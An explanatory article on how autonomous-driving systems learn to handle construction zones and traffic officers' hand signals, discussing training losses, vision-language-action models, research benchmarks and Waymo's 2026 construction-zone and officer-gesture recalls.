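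Averaging the loss gives rare scenes little weight, as in the first section's example of an officer who overrides one green light in 10,000. Suppose the network gives waiting a probability of only 1 per cent in that one recording (another made-up figure). The recording adds 4.6 to the total loss (using natural logarithms), but only 0.00046 to the average. If the network raises its probability for the correct trajectory from 99.0 to 99.1 per cent in the other 9,999 recordings, the average loss falls by about 0.001. That is about twice as much as it would fall if the network learned to obey the officer, unless developers give the rare scene extra weight.

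The formula has no term for why the driver waited. Parameters that produce the right trajectory score well whatever feature of the scene they respond to, so a network can learn to wait in response to something that wasn't the driver's reason.

Copying human drivers also teaches a network little about recovering from mistakes they rarely make, so companies also train and test in simulators. They need closed-loop simulations, in which other vehicles react to the car, because the traffic in a replayed recording, as Waymo explains, carries on regardless of what the car does. In a closed-loop simulation, a system can try setting off early and get a penalty when it meets the van. This provides the kind of evidence about interventions that Pearl said passive data could not supply.

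### From cameras to a path in one network

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, without separately built stages. It needs no fixed list of labels, so it can in principle use cues no engineer thought of, such as the angle of a worker's shoulders or the way a queue of cars has bunched up. But nobody can read off the two numbers from the street-sweeper example. If a car using this model drives through a gap in the cones, the estimate that the lane was closed and the importance given to that fact may both be spread across millions of parameters.

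As a compromise, Sahu and colleagues trained a network to output the lane boundaries, the edge of the work zone and several possible trajectories together, so an engineer can see where the network has placed the boundary marked by the cones. In an early version, the same output units produced both the boundaries and the trajectories. Trajectory predictions improved substantially when a separate part of the network produced them, with access to the boundary features. In simulated work zones, a later version scored 63.0 on a scale that combines progress and infractions, compared with 59.3 for SimLingo, a general driving model 40 times its size. Sahu and colleagues designed their model for work zones, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of representing the boundary than about driving in general.

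People in the industry also use "end to end" to describe training all the parts of a network together. When the network produces a bad trajectory, the error signal passes back through every part, so the early parts learn to keep the information that the later ones use. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted by Understanding AI, points out that a system can have separate parts and still be trained this way.

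### Writing a reason before driving

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Developers train it on a large share of what people have written, so it may associate an orange cone with roadworks before any training on driving data. A vision-language-action model outputs a trajectory, often with written reasoning.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published the parameters of one such family, Alpamayo, and a paper on the first model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model cuts each camera image into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels yields 160 tokens. The model also takes in the car's recent motion and any text instruction. Its language backbone then writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. One example, given in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action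 Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

A separate module then generates the trajectory using a process related to diffusion, which image generators use. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. The module estimates the direction in which these values should change and moves them a small step that way, taking ten steps by default. During training, engineers mix the values from a real drive with random noise, and the module learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the real values. Standard equations for vehicle motion, which need no training, convert the final values into a 6.4-second trajectory.

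The written explanation may not reflect how the system chose its path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a trajectory module that can access, at every layer, the backbone's stored results for its entire input. That input includes the images and the car's motion as well as the written explanation, so nothing in the design forces the path to depend on the explanation. When Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of the text, the path changed much less than when they blanked the cameras.

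NVIDIA used a version of the imitation loss that trains the model to give high probability to the written reason as well as to the human driver's trajectory. This required example reasons, and engineers strongly influenced their form. They drew up a closed list of 15 driving decisions, such as yielding, changing lane and briefly crossing a lane line to get round an obstacle. For each clip, human and automatic labellers first noted what in the scene might have influenced the driver. They could use only the two seconds before the decision, so they could not explain braking by something that had not happened yet. They then chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering, and wrote a short explanation linking these to their causes. NVIDIA collected 700,000 video segments with such labels.

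The list of decisions includes stopping for a school bus, and the list of suggested causes includes construction, but neither includes a person directing traffic. Labellers could still record a flagger as a cause, because that list was open-ended, but they would have had to file the resulting stop under a decision meant for something else, such as yielding to a pedestrian.

After the copying stage, NVIDIA trained the model further with rewards. Another AI model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference, and a simple program checked whether the path matched the stated decision. A third part of the reward scored the path with a weighted sum, much like the planning cost, of its distance from the human driver's path, any collision, and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). The sum has no term for entering a closed lane. A smooth path through a gap in the cones hits nothing,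 so the sum penalizes only its distance from the human driver's path.

Training on written reasons improved the results. On difficult scenes, the best of six attempted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the one the human driver took, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained only on trajectories. The paper also reports that in 75 simulated scenes the car left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters, although the other traffic followed its recorded paths and did not react to the car.

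According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), Alpamayo 2 Super, a later model in the family, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of video. It can draw boxes round the objects its answers refer to and output short decisions, such as "yield", that a conventional planner can use. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) introduced training software in which simulated traffic reacts to the car. The Alpamayo models are too large to run in cars, so developers use them to train smaller ones. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models around the end of 2026.

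The two earlier Alpamayo models take in four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds. If a traffic officer raised and lowered an arm three seconds ago, none of those frames would show it, so a developer would have to add some form of memory.

A model could also represent the meaning of a scene without written sentences. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods for putting an intermediate step between observation and action. Some use text. Others predict future images or maps of occupied space, simulate what comes next in internal numbers that nobody can read directly, or look up traffic law or consult other tools. The survey points out that "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings as words, but a driver avoids both objects in the same way. Work zones present the opposite problem, because a flagger's STOP and SLOW signs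 look alike but require opposite actions.

### What the companies have published

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that already carries passengers without a driver. One part quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose format the network learns. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Training passes errors back through the whole network, but the network still outputs explicit objects and road features that engineers can check. Waymo then uses large "teacher" versions to train smaller "student" versions that run in the car.

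In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo says in its 2026 post that the model supplies similar "hints" about a police officer's hand signals. It also says such models are too slow, and too poor at judging space, to control the car themselves. A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists "rationales" among the outputs, so the system may produce some reasoning in words.

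Waymo's software could represent a closed lane or an officer's order in any of these places, but neither post explains how much weight a hint carries when the rest of the network would produce a different trajectory. Waymo also doesn't list the traffic laws in the checking layer or explain how that layer treats a solid line that a road crew has overridden. Understanding AI got few details about how the network learns to represent objects, and could only suggest that the method resembles one Waymo researchers published in 2024.

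Tesla's public account is shorter. Tesla (2026) calls version 14.2 of its driving software "end-to-end driving models". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, wrote in October 2025 that one network takes in camera images, navigation maps and the car's own motion, and that training adjusts the whole network together, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He argued that the network learns human values by copying human drivers. One of his examples was briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, as the car on the invented street has to do. But the lane may look just as empty while the worker is still showing STOP, so the network would have to learn that the sign matters even when the lane looks clear. Elluswamy said Tesla has tools for interpreting the network and selects the most valuable recordings from its fleet. Teslarati's report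 does not give the criteria for that selection or the loss the network trains on.

Wayve, a British company that licenses its software to carmakers, also favours a single large network. Company slides by Fabris say it works with any set of sensors and without high-definition maps, so it at least doesn't rely on a map made before the cones were put out. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a network that has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second. But in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the company could not just add data and hope that hallucinations would go away, and that safety had to be part of the design. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI looked for a description of how it works and found none. A 2026 funding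 announcement on the site of one investor, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, promised robotaxi trials with Uber that year and cars for private buyers from 2027.

An outsider could not tell from these accounts whether a car that drove into a closed lane had failed to detect the cones or had given them too little weight. Defect reports to NHTSA can sometimes make this clear, because the company has to describe what went wrong. Waymo has filed such reports about construction zones.

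## How well do driving systems handle construction zones?

In 2026 Waymo reported 24 events in which its driverless cars entered freeway construction zones or closed freeway lanes. The company filed two recalls over them and reported no collisions or injuries. It said some of the events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

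Outside researchers cannot run Waymo's software, but they have tested similar components on pictures of work zones. Their results help explain how a car could miss a row of cones.

### Finding the cones

Ghosh and colleagues built the ROADWork dataset from 7,416 images. They took 2,338 around Pittsburgh with a phone in a car and picked the other 5,078 from a public collection of road-inspection video. They labelled 15 kinds of object, including workers, police officers, drums and arrow boards. They also marked whether each work zone was active, since a cone in a car park doesn't close a road. Nearly all the images show daytime scenes in good weather, so the scores mostly reflect performance in easy conditions.

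The team first tested two open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever the user names in words. Neither had been trained specially for roadworks. The usual score in such tests is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high if a detector finds most of the objects, raises few false alarms and outlines objects accurately. The better open-vocabulary detector scored 4.2, while Mask R-CNN, a 2017 detector design, scored 30.4 after training on ROADWork.

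Unfamiliar names may explain part of that gap, but they can't explain all of it. A detector trained on everyday captions may rarely have seen the phrase "tubular marker", but simpler words also gave poor results. When the team used an open-vocabulary detector to speed up their own labelling, they gave it only the words "cone", "drum", "vehicle" and "traffic sign", and it made so many mistakes that they discarded its labels and assigned every category by hand.

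A score of 30.4 is less bad than it looks, because AP is strict about outlines. When an outline had to overlap the true one by only half, the trained detector scored 48.2. It scored 44.5 on objects that appeared large in the image and 13.3 on small ones, such as distant cones. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so a detector that picks up cones only at close range leaves the planner little time to respond. The test used single photographs, while Waymo's cars also have lidar and can combine many frames.

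Two simple changes helped models detect and read signs. Pasting extra copies of signs into the training images raised the detection score by 7.1 points. Cropping and enlarging each sign before reading it improved the accuracy of the text by 14.2 per cent. These changes made up for a shortage of examples and pixels, but neither teaches a model what DETOUR means.

Training also helped the team find additional work zones in unlabelled images at 12.8 times the earlier rate, with fewer false alarms. This may be the most useful result for a developer who wants to give such scenes extra weight in training.

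### From objects to a path

Ghosh and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to describe their sequence of a worker turning a sign from STOP to SLOW. The model got part of the scene wrong.

They then trained such models on their own descriptions of work zones. They scored the results with SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relations in a machine's description with those in a human's. Training raised the score by 32.8 points, but the models still described many things that were not there. Supplying a list of objects from the trained detector reduced these errors and added another 3.9 points. One person wrote all the reference descriptions in a consistent vocabulary, so some of the 32.8 points probably came from learning to write like that person. This is less likely to explain the 3.9 points, which came from tying the words to objects that a detector had found.

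For the driving test, the team reconstructed the route that the recording car had driven in each 30-second stretch of video, then had models predict that route from an image. About 75 per cent of the predicted paths were within half a degree of the driven one, an error of about 44 centimetres at 50 metres. Only about 54 per cent of the predictions of where the car would end up were that close.

These are good results for learning from human drivers, but they measure only closeness to one recorded route. A one-metre error counts the same whether it takes the car towards the middle of the open lane or into the trench. The measure also leaves out timing, so a model could do well on the STOP and SLOW scene by drawing the correct route past the cones while the worker was still showing STOP.

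WZPlanner outputs the edge of the work zone, so it represents where a trench begins. It modestly outperformed a much larger general model in a simulator that penalises infractions.

These scores don't estimate how well a robotaxi fleet would handle construction zones. The ROADWork models were trained on only a few thousand pictures, and stronger vision-language models have appeared since 2024. The ROADWork team took its own photographs on urban, suburban and rural roads in and around one city, while WorkIng, the dataset by Xie and colleagues, covers only motorways, where Waymo's cars had problems.

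### What happened on the freeways

Waymo gave its account of the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). That recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, all able to drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo filed the second recall, 26E086, on 19 November, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

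| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones (one event, then five) | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again; updated the software from 16 June |
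| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes (eight events) | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway rides; filed the second recall |

Press accounts are vague about the last three events. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) places them a few days after the update of 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the exact date, citing the recall documents. That date is consistent with California's restriction of Waymo's permit on 11 November, reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

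Waymo's report on the first recall carries a submission date of 17 June, which most news stories repeat, but NHTSA (2026) gives the report date as 12 June in its letter of acknowledgement. The earlier date would explain why Waymo promised, in the version dated 17 June, to update the filing once it had deployed a remedy, even though it wrote in the amended version of 2 July that it had begun installing one on 16 June.

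That remedy included new software, which was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. The software also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance, and enabled more remote assistance, in which people elsewhere respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a path. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars four days later.

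Waymo presented both recalls as responsible practice. In June it told Quartz (2026) that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, informed regulators and decided to file the recall. In November it attributed the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances, as Claims Journal reports, and was still working on a remedy. Its cars are staying off freeways for now.

None of the 24 entries led to a collision, which matters above all to the road crews. California's DMV described the zones as active ones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", in a statement Rivers quotes. But 24 entries are too few to show that entering such zones is safe, though the cars may well have been avoiding solid objects competently throughout. If each entry had a one-in-ten chance of a collision, 24 in a row without one would still happen about 8 per cent of the time. That figure also assumes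 the entries were independent, and several cars that run the same software and enter on the same day may be repeating one mistake.

### Failing to recognise the zone

The Phoenix case looks simpler. Waymo wrote that its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", but this could describe several faults. The software may have failed to detect the signs, detected them without reading them, or read them without connecting the words to the ramp ahead. ROADWork's results suggest that more examples and sharper images would help with detecting and reading signs. Connecting a sign to the right ramp is closer to what most people mean by understanding.

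On the behavioural account of understanding, a car that drives past a closure sign has failed, whatever the reason. A tester could then find out how far the failure extends by putting a barrier across the ramp or parking a police car there. If the car stopped for these, its problem would be with signs rather than with closures in general.

According to the internal-model account, the fault was in the car's model of the road, which showed the closed ramp as open. Every later step may have been sensible given that mistake. A person who misses the sign while checking a mirror makes the same error, and nobody concludes that they don't know what a closed ramp is.

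A driver who missed the sign would normally notice the construction zone a few seconds later from the drums and parked trucks. Waymo described the defect as one in which a car "may enter and drive at speed" in a construction zone. A missed sign can explain why the car entered, but for it to keep driving at speed, the software must also have missed the evidence inside the zone, or detected it and not slowed down enough.

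Advance information about planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp without the car having to read any signs. This benefits road crews, but it also means that handling planned closures without error is weaker evidence that the car can recognise one. The information doesn't help when a crew closes a lane without notice.

### Recognising the zone and entering it anyway

Waymo's report also lists a different kind of cause for the Bay Area events, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", but doesn't name the hazards. Merging traffic could plausibly have been one of them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". A planner that adds up penalties, like the one in the street-sweeper example, could register the lane as closed and still choose it because the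 penalty for risking a collision was higher.

Putting another hazard first is sometimes right. If a lorry is about to hit the car, a good driver swerves through the cones, and California law allows for that. The explanation therefore depends largely on the word "inappropriately". A driver who understands construction zones would usually brake for merging traffic. If forced through the cones, the same driver would drive very slowly and look for a way out.

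The error therefore concerns what the zone means. Treating a lane as closed involves accepting that people on foot may be in it, that the road surface may be missing, and that an empty stretch isn't necessarily open to traffic. A system that applies the right label but draws few of these consequences is somewhat like Brandom's parrot. Part of Waymo's remedy addresses this link between label and consequence by making the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

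A tester could tell a car that missed the cones from one with the wrong priorities by making the closure more obvious. Adding an arrow board and a second row of drums should stop a car that overlooked the cones from entering the lane, but should make little difference to a car that registered the closure and ranked something else above it. In Dennett's terms, the first car is easiest to predict if we treat it as having a false belief about the lane, and the second if we treat it as having a true belief and the wrong preferences.

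On the internal-model account, whether the software understood the construction zone depends on what it predicted would happen in the closed lane. If it predicted that the lane would be clear because it looked empty, its model of construction zones was poor, even if its label was accurate. If it predicted the dangers correctly but gave them too little weight, its model was sound. In that case, the software would answer all of Pearl's what-if questions correctly, but the car would still drive into the lane.

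Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or", which may mean that different cars failed in different ways. The faults can also combine in a single car. Software that estimates a 50 per cent chance that a coned lane is closed might stay out of it on a quiet road but enter it under pressure from merging traffic. A good remedy for such a car is to slow down when it detects signs of a possible closure, without waiting for certainty.

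### Closed lanes again, after the fix

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Koopman argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating the spring events on 11 April, without waiting for more incidents a week later. He counted this as Waymo's third quick fix that ended in further incidents and a recall, after those for flooded roads and stopped school buses. The autumn events strengthen his complaint because they happened after the June recall.

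He complains about how Waymo runs its safety process. The repeats may also show that the software lacks understanding, depending on what each fix changed.

Waymo described its April measures as operational, though they included improved awareness of freeway closures and response to them. The cars that failed in May faced a different kind of marking, a line of cones beside the open lane instead of a sign on a ramp. A person who had learned from the ramp closures would apply that knowledge to the cones, but the software may have learned nothing it could apply if the measures mostly gave cars the locations of planned closures.

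The 6 November update is hard to judge for a similar reason. According to the filing, as quoted by Wilkins, the update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That sounds more like keeping cars away from closures than improving how they handle them. If so, the three events of 9 November show that the avoidance measures had gaps, but are weak evidence of what the software had learned.

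The June update is the best test, because Waymo wrote it to correct both recognition and priority and then installed it on every driverless car. Closed-lane events reappear in the record from 1 October, but the numbers are hard to compare. Waymo reported 13 events over 38 days in spring, with freeway driving restricted for part of that time, and 11 over 40 days in autumn, with more vehicles under recall. The June report does not count the closures that the cars handled correctly. The update may have removed most of the errors if the cars met ten times as many closures in autumn, but it achieved little if they met the same number.

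On the behavioural account, the repeated failures still count against Waymo. Cones are one of the plainest ways to close a lane, and its cars drove past them in May and again in November, after an update meant to prevent it. The system may handle most closed freeway lanes, but it would be generous to say that it understands them in general. It may also do better on other roads, since both recalls concern only freeways. But we would expect a person who knew what cones meant on a city street to know it on a freeway too, though perhaps with less time to react.

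On the internal-model account, these incidents don't settle whether the software understands construction zones, because an incomplete fix and a missing concept can produce the same list of incidents. People also repeat mistakes they understand. Comparing entries per thousand closures before and after June would show how well the update worked. To find out what the software had learned, engineers could replay the 24 scenes in a simulator with drums in place of cones, the merging traffic removed, or a worker standing in the lane. If the software had only memorized the original scenes, it would start to fail as they changed.

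## Can a driving system follow a person directing traffic?

Unlike a row of cones, which means the same thing all day, an officer at a junction may stop a lane, release it and stop it again within a minute, using only posture and movement. To follow someone directing traffic, driving software has to find them among everyone else on the street, track their body over time and classify the gesture. It also has to judge whether the person has authority over traffic, work out which vehicles the gesture is for, and treat the command as in force until someone lifts it.

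Finding a person, tracking their arms and telling a raised palm from a beckoning hand are pattern recognition tasks, so engineers can label thousands of clips and train a network on them. Authority over traffic is harder to label, because an officer buying coffee wears the same uniform as one directing traffic. Judging whom a gesture is for takes some geometry, but knowing what the officer is trying to achieve also helps, since officers normally release only lanes whose paths don't cross at any one time. How long a command lasts depends almost entirely on its purpose.

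A mistake at any of the six steps can make the result wrong. If a system handled each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right in only about 83 per cent of encounters.

Waymo showed in 2019 that its software could follow a traffic officer's hand signals at least once. Glon, in *Waymo’s self-driving prototype obeys a traffic cop’s hand signals*, describes a speeded-up company video from Tempe, Arizona, in which a Chrysler Pacifica minivan reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out. The software marks the officer in the middle with a yellow rectangle, and the car stops and goes as directed. Waymo had begun training its cars to respond to hand signals in 2016, starting with those cyclists use. By Glon's account, the car obeyed the officer because it had already detected that the lights were out. This made Tempe an easy test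 of whether the car would obey an officer, since the officer's signals couldn't conflict with a green light.

Officers' gestures are also harder to learn from recordings in which the traffic light gives the same instruction. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, give the example of a controller who waves traffic forward while the light is green. A recording of that scene shows cars going, but not whether the drivers were following the light or the controller. Only recordings in which the two conflict can show that, and those are rare. Partly for this reason, Bossen et al. doubt that a network trained only to produce a path will also learn to interpret gestures.

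They also distinguish an agent's "self-intention", what it intends to do next, from its "cross-intention", what it wants others to do. Prediction software mostly estimates self-intention. It may correctly forecast that an officer will stand still for the next five seconds, but that forecast doesn't help the car determine whether to go.

### Naming the gesture

Bossen and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models could interpret traffic gestures without special training. They filmed one actor performing eight short routines in a closed room, against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. The routines included "reverse", "follow" and "hail", and two compound ones in which the actor signals for the car at the camera's position to stop and for other traffic to go through. The team also drove a Tesla around a town where police were directing traffic for a bicycle race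 and published 18 unlabelled videos from its four cameras, but all the scores come from the videos of the actor.

The three models, VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, were small enough to run on a single graphics card without an internet connection. Each received eight frames at a time, or about a quarter of a second of video.

In the first test, the models described what they saw, and a program measured how similar each description was to a reference caption. The program converted each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compared the directions of the two vectors, a measure called cosine similarity. Identical texts score 1. In a trial run, paraphrases with the same meaning scored about 0.80, and the team treated scores of 0.55 or less as low accuracy. The models averaged between 0.44 and 0.50. But captions by other licensed drivers averaged 0.54, so differences in wording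 must have lowered the scores, as well as mistakes about gestures.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. VideoLLaMA3 averaged 0.59 when the team asked it to describe the person's posture and movements in detail, and about 0.51 when they told it that it was an autonomous vehicle and asked what the gesture was. Describing the movements seems to have been easier than interpreting them, though the detailed descriptions may have scored higher simply because longer text shares more words with the reference.

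In the second, stricter test, the models had to choose one of nine labels for each of 62 clips. The table gives the share of correct answers and the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most examples of a gesture and rarely applies that gesture's label to other clips.

| Who classified the clips | Correct answers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, from their captions | 72% | 0.70 |
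| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips, so its score of 33 per cent mostly reflects how often "stop" was correct. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" (hailing a taxi) for 53 of them. VideoLLaMA3 did fairly well on "stop" and "hail", with F1 scores above 0.70, but it mistook "reverse" for "stop".

That last mistake is understandable. The actor signalled "reverse" by pushing flat palms towards the car and drawing them back, and a quarter of a second of this looks a lot like a stop gesture. One of the human drivers described such a clip as almost a signal to stop or slow down. People scored only 0.70, even with the advantage of knowing the whole video and its title. But even when given the entire "reverse" video, VideoLLaMA2 still described a stop gesture, and Qwen2 described a person who might be saying hello or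 goodbye.

In the third test, someone read the captions of the "reverse" video aloud to a participant, who acted them out. A program then compared the participant's pose with that of the actor in the video. The average error was about 300 for the reference caption, 400 for the VideoLLaMA models and 600 for Qwen2. This is a rough measure because the test covered only one video, the participant and the actor differed in height, and the score gave no extra weight to the hands, which can change the meaning of a gesture.

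The clips show one actor in a bare room, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would perform at a busy junction. They are also weak evidence about a robotaxi on the road in late 2026, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, much stronger ones have appeared since, and Waymo trained its own for driving. The confusion between "reverse" and "stop" is more likely to persist, because it comes partly from how short the clips are. NVIDIA's two earlier Alpamayo models, which take in 0.4 seconds of video, would have little more information for telling the two gestures apart.

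### Who may give orders, and to whom

An officer's directions override the traffic lights but a passer-by's do not, so the software has to estimate whether the person directing traffic is an officer. It can use the uniform or reflective vest, a patrol car parked at an angle, the person's position in the road, and whether other drivers are obeying. None of these is conclusive, since anyone can buy a reflective vest and an officer who has just come from a crash may be in plain clothes.

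How sure the car needs to be depends on what the person is telling it to do. Let p be the probability that the person has authority, D the cost of disobeying someone who has it, and O the cost of obeying someone who does not. Obeying has the lower expected cost when

p > O / (O + D)

Suppose the penalty is 100 points for wrongly entering a junction and 1 point for wrongly waiting. If a person signals "stop", the penalty is 100 for ignoring a real officer and 1 for obeying an impostor, so the car should stop whenever the probability that the person is a real officer is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the same person waves the car through a red light, the penalties are reversed, and the car should go only if that probability is above about 99 per cent. The car may therefore be right to stop for someone in a yellow vest who might not be an officer, but wrong to follow the same person's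 signal through a red light.

A careful human driver does something similar, but both thresholds cause trouble for a robotaxi. If it stops whenever there is a 1 per cent chance that the person signalling is an officer, it will stop for pranksters and for people who want to rob the passenger. Requiring 99 per cent certainty before it follows a signal to go will sometimes leave it stationary in front of a real officer who is waving it on, holding up traffic until remote staff intervene.

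The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the car can see. A mistaken wave is much less dangerous if the car has a clear view in both directions and nothing is coming. Bossen and colleagues point out that people with no authority can still give a driver useful information, for example by acting as a lookout where the driver's view is blocked. A woman waving both arms in front of a washed-out bridge has no official power to stop traffic, but any sensible driver would stop for her. Software that sorted people into officers to obey and pedestrians to ignore would drive past her.

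Even a real officer's gesture may be meant for somebody else. In the compound routines, one hand holds back the car with the camera while the other sends different vehicles through. A system that correctly recognised "go" but applied it to itself would move when it should wait. The nine-label test largely avoided this problem because it covered only the gesture towards the camera.

Human drivers often settle doubts by making eye contact with an officer, pointing at themselves, raising their eyebrows and waiting for a nod. An officer can't have this exchange with an empty driver's seat, and Bossen and colleagues ask whether people will still use the same gestures once they know nobody is driving.

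A car may also recognise an order as coming from an officer and still be unable to comply. Hogan asks what happens if police divert traffic onto a freeway, where the robotaxi isn't allowed to go. This is now a practical problem for Waymo in California, because the company has barred its cars from freeways.

### When the officer disappears from view

Claims Journal reports that Waymo's second recall of 19 November 2026 followed a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. This is a case of occlusion, in which one thing blocks another from the sensors' view. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's recall notice, says that a car might not stay stopped after first stopping for an officer's gesture, and could then enter the junction without permission and risk a crash. Together,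 the two reports suggest that the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of them, and drove on as though the order no longer applied. Neither report says what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt.

The recall covers the same 4,488 vehicles as the one for closed freeway lanes. According to 界面, it affects software older than a 17 September update, while Claims Journal says Waymo completed the update on 6 November. Both dates would be right if Waymo released the update in September and took seven weeks to install it on every car. Either way, as Rivers notes, Waymo had fixed this fault before it filed the recall.

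A car can fail in this way without having misread the gesture. An invented junction shows how. The light is green, but an officer has stopped the car's lane to let cross traffic through. A lorry then pulls up between them. Suppose that the officer's stops last 30 seconds on average and that the release is equally likely to come at any moment. The probability that the stop is still in force t seconds after the officer was last visible is then

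P(t) = e^(−t/30)

This gives 94 per cent after two seconds and 72 per cent after ten. A system that stores the last command can use these figures. A classifier that uses only the current image has just a lorry and a green light to go on. If officers override one green light in 10,000, as in the earlier example, it will estimate the chance of a stop at about 0.01 per cent, however recently the officer raised a hand.

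The system that remembers the officer's signal can do better by also watching the traffic. Suppose a car is eight times as likely to cross in front while the stop is in force as after the officer has lifted it. Seeing one such car then multiplies the odds that the stop is still in force by eight.

| Time since the lorry hid the officer | Each moment read afresh | Last command remembered | Last command remembered, and a car has just crossed in front |
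|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.01% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 72% | 95% |

If the remembered figures are wrong, they are probably too low. A lorry that blocks the car's view of the officer usually blocks the officer's view of the car too, and few officers would wave on a driver who can't see the signal. Human drivers allow for this without thinking, but the formula leaves it out.

It is also odd to treat an order as a probability that fades. With the same penalties as before, including 1 point for each further second of waiting, a planner would set off once the chance that the order to stop still held fell below 1 per cent. With no new information, that would happen after about 138 seconds. The officer might well have finished with the cross traffic by then, but nobody would have given the car permission to go.

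A simpler design keeps the order itself in memory. Let H be 1 while the officer is holding the lane and 0 otherwise:

- If the officer signals this lane to stop, set H to 1.
- If the officer releases this lane, set H to 0.
- If neither happens, leave H as it was.

Because of the last line, nothing changes when the lorry arrives, and the car waits. The same line also covers an officer who lowers an arm after giving the signal.

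Following an officer's signals is different from remembering that the officer exists. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight but Not Out of Mind*, gave driving software a way to reason about hidden objects. In one of their scenes, a car turning right hides a cyclist, who later reappears. A detector working alone would lose the cyclist and then report a new one. Their system takes the detector's output and searches for the explanation that best fits a set of written rules. It can infer that the cyclist is still behind the car and predict that they will reappear.

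At the invented junction, such a system would keep track of the officer while the lorry blocked its view. It would need another rule to keep track of the officer's order, because an order can still apply after the officer leaves, if a colleague takes over, and can end with a wave of the hand while the officer is in full view. Engineers could probably add this rule, since the system's rules are written out. A single large network would have to learn the same thing from training.

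Under the three-line rule, a car waits indefinitely if the officer drives away without releasing it. A person sees the officer leave, notices that other drivers are obeying the traffic lights again, and concludes that the lights now apply. To do the same, the software needs some representation of why the officer was there. Engineers can keep adding conditions for ending an order, but they have to think of each one.

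It isn't clear which of these Waymo's cars lacked. The software may have stored no memory of the order, discarded it too soon, or kept it but gave something else higher priority. In the school-bus defect that NHTSA published in 2025, stopped cars also set off again too early, but because of a mistaken inference rather than a lapse of memory.

The same doubt applies to the remedy. Waymo may have prevented a repeat by making its cars wait for a fixed time, for example 20 seconds, after they last detected a stop signal. A tester could check for this by varying how long the lorry stays. A car on a timer would set off after the same delay every time, whatever the cross traffic was doing.

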